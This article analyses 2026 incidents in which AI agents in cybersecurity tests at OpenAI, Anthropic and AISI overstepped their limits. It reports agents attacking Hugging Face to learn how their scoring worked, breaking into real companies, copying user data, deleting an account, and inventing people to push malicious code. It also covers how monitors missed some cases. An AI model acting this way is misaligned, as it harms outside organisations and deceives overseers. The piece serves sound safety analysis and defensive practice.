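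METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Installing software was possible, permitted and assumed. The agents could also send each other messages, but this was neither permitted nor assumed, and a list of their tools would not have included it.

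OpenAI had an earlier warning in late June, when agents gained administrator access to the same service. OpenAI told METR that it paused some tests in early July, dealt with the vulnerability behind that access, and switched to a fresh copy of the service. It approved a restart on 7 July, but other routes remained open, and by the next day agents were communicating through the service again.

The tasks also contributed, as the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scoring worked. They also expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI ran no such check.

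Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Knowing more clearly what they were allowed to do would therefore not have been enough to stop them.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that they may have missed errors or deception in its work. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the company's safeguards worked and how training had produced the behaviour.

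### Agents that were told they had no internet access

Anthropic's incidents involved a more basic mistake. In seven test runs, four Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models could attack. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026.

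| Model | What it did | How it regarded the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Said they were simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Concluded at first that they were simulated |
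| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | Knew the company was real but thought it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details | Thought they were part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that the company was in scope, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic paused a copy of the run and asked whether the attack was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model answered every time that it didn't have permission.

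Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with one thing changed, which gives better evidence about causes than the incidents alone. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference.

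Mythos 5 was harder to stop. During the incident, the model identified only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems, but separate copies identified 79% when Anthropic showed them each piece by itself. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but not significantly less likely to continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

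When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started when its original target went offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during the actual incident, but the command for doing so didn't work. Its operators were therefore wrong about two of its available actions, since they believed it could abandon the task and couldn't reach the internet.

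These replays are limited because they start partway through a run, after the model has committed to a course of action, and because in the longer ones another Claude model simulates the outside systems' responses. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident as closely as the others.

### Agents that had internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) knew its agents could reach the internet, because it had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

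In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm and says no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

AISI knew that its agents had internet access but didn't foresee that they would use it to deceive strangers. This kind of mistake is easy to make with general-purpose tools. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid such behaviour, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

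All seven models worked on the same kind of challenge, so the results give a rough comparison of their propensities.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The model seems to have mattered a great deal, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, and AISI's summary doesn't break those runs down by model. The faulty prompts can't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

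### What would have prevented each incident

The next table covers one change at a time. "Fewer tools" means removing access the operators had intended to give, and "correct configuration" means making the system work as they believed it did. "Different goal" means a solvable task with clear limits and a way to stop. "Better-behaved model" means another existing model, since a model that never did anything wrong would by definition prevent every incident.

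The entries are inferences from the published reports. "Lower risk" means the change would probably have made the incident less likely without ruling it out, and "open" means the answer is unclear from the reports.

| Incident | Fewer tools | Closer supervision | Different goal | Better-behaved model | Correct configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Open | Open | Open | Open | Probably |
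| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Nothing to remove | Probably | Lower risk | Lower risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, research model | Nothing to remove | Probably | Probably | Lower risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Nothing to remove | Probably | Probably | Lower risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Nothing to remove | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| AISI | Yes | Probably | Lower risk | Lower risk | No |

Correct configuration would probably have prevented more of these incidents than any other measure. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, the attack grew out of projects that agents organised together, so real isolation would probably have prevented it. But at AISI the internet connection was working as intended, and only a decision to restrict it would have helped.

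The entries for OpenAI are mostly open because METR's investigation was limited. Removing the software service might have stopped the agents from working together, but they needed it for their tasks and found a few ways to communicate without it. METR thinks the misuse filters, which OpenAI had turned off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but checking this was outside its remit. METR also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

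The case for supervision depends mainly on automatic checks, which can keep up with an agent that works overnight. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the misuse filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Another of its monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

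In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each still did so about 30% of the time. Because the two newer models' outputs correctly described the environment as simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

### Why the incidents can't rank the causes

The incidents in the table can't show that configuration matters most and the model's behaviour matters less, because they come from a selected sample. An agent appears in these reports only if it attempted something harmful and nothing stopped it soon enough. Every incident therefore has several necessary causes, and removing any of them would have prevented it. A cause present in every incident doesn't explain why these agents caused harm and others didn't.

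Comparing causes requires data on the runs in which nothing went wrong, too. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, where every agent had internet access, the rate was about one in 12. Access was necessary in both places but not sufficient, and it can't explain the large difference between the two rates.

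The two rates measure different things, however. Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action. The models, tasks and search methods also differed, and Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident. METR's data don't allow a comparable rate for OpenAI, because they cover only agents that used the message board or showed signs of the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and called the behaviour misaligned. Under either diagnosis, the incidents required the misconfiguration, so whether an incident is "really" about configuration or the model may have no answer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*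 quotes Anthropic's July warning that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The incidents are also unusual because they all happened in cybersecurity tests, where the operators had asked agents to break into something and had turned off the normal misuse filters. An invoice agent has no such instructions. Its most expensive failure might be a steady series of small duplicate payments, and outside investigators are unlikely to spend six days on those.

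A few incidents are still enough to show that a leading AI company can be wrong about what its agents can do, and that an agent can recognise an action as out of scope and do it anyway. They also weaken the practical case for starting with a list of tools, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists were missing the most important entry.

### Testing the limits

A company can check its assumptions by attempting a forbidden action itself. Someone in the finance department could use the invoice agent's login to send $5,001 to another of the company's own accounts. If the bank accepts the payment, the limit isn't being enforced. The company could also try to reach an outside website from the agent's server, search the server for forgotten passwords, and confirm that the command to stop the agent works. It would need to repeat these tests after every change, as OpenAI's restart in July illustrates.

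Such a test can prove that an action is possible, but not that it is impossible. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas an employee checking the invoice agent might give up after an hour. AISI now plans to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it can go.

The company can also limit the damage without knowing every way the agent could cause it. It could keep $60,000 in the account the agent uses and the rest of its cash at a bank where the agent has no login. If the agent then sent money from the first account in a way the company had overlooked, the company could lose no more than the balance, provided the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically from the other bank.
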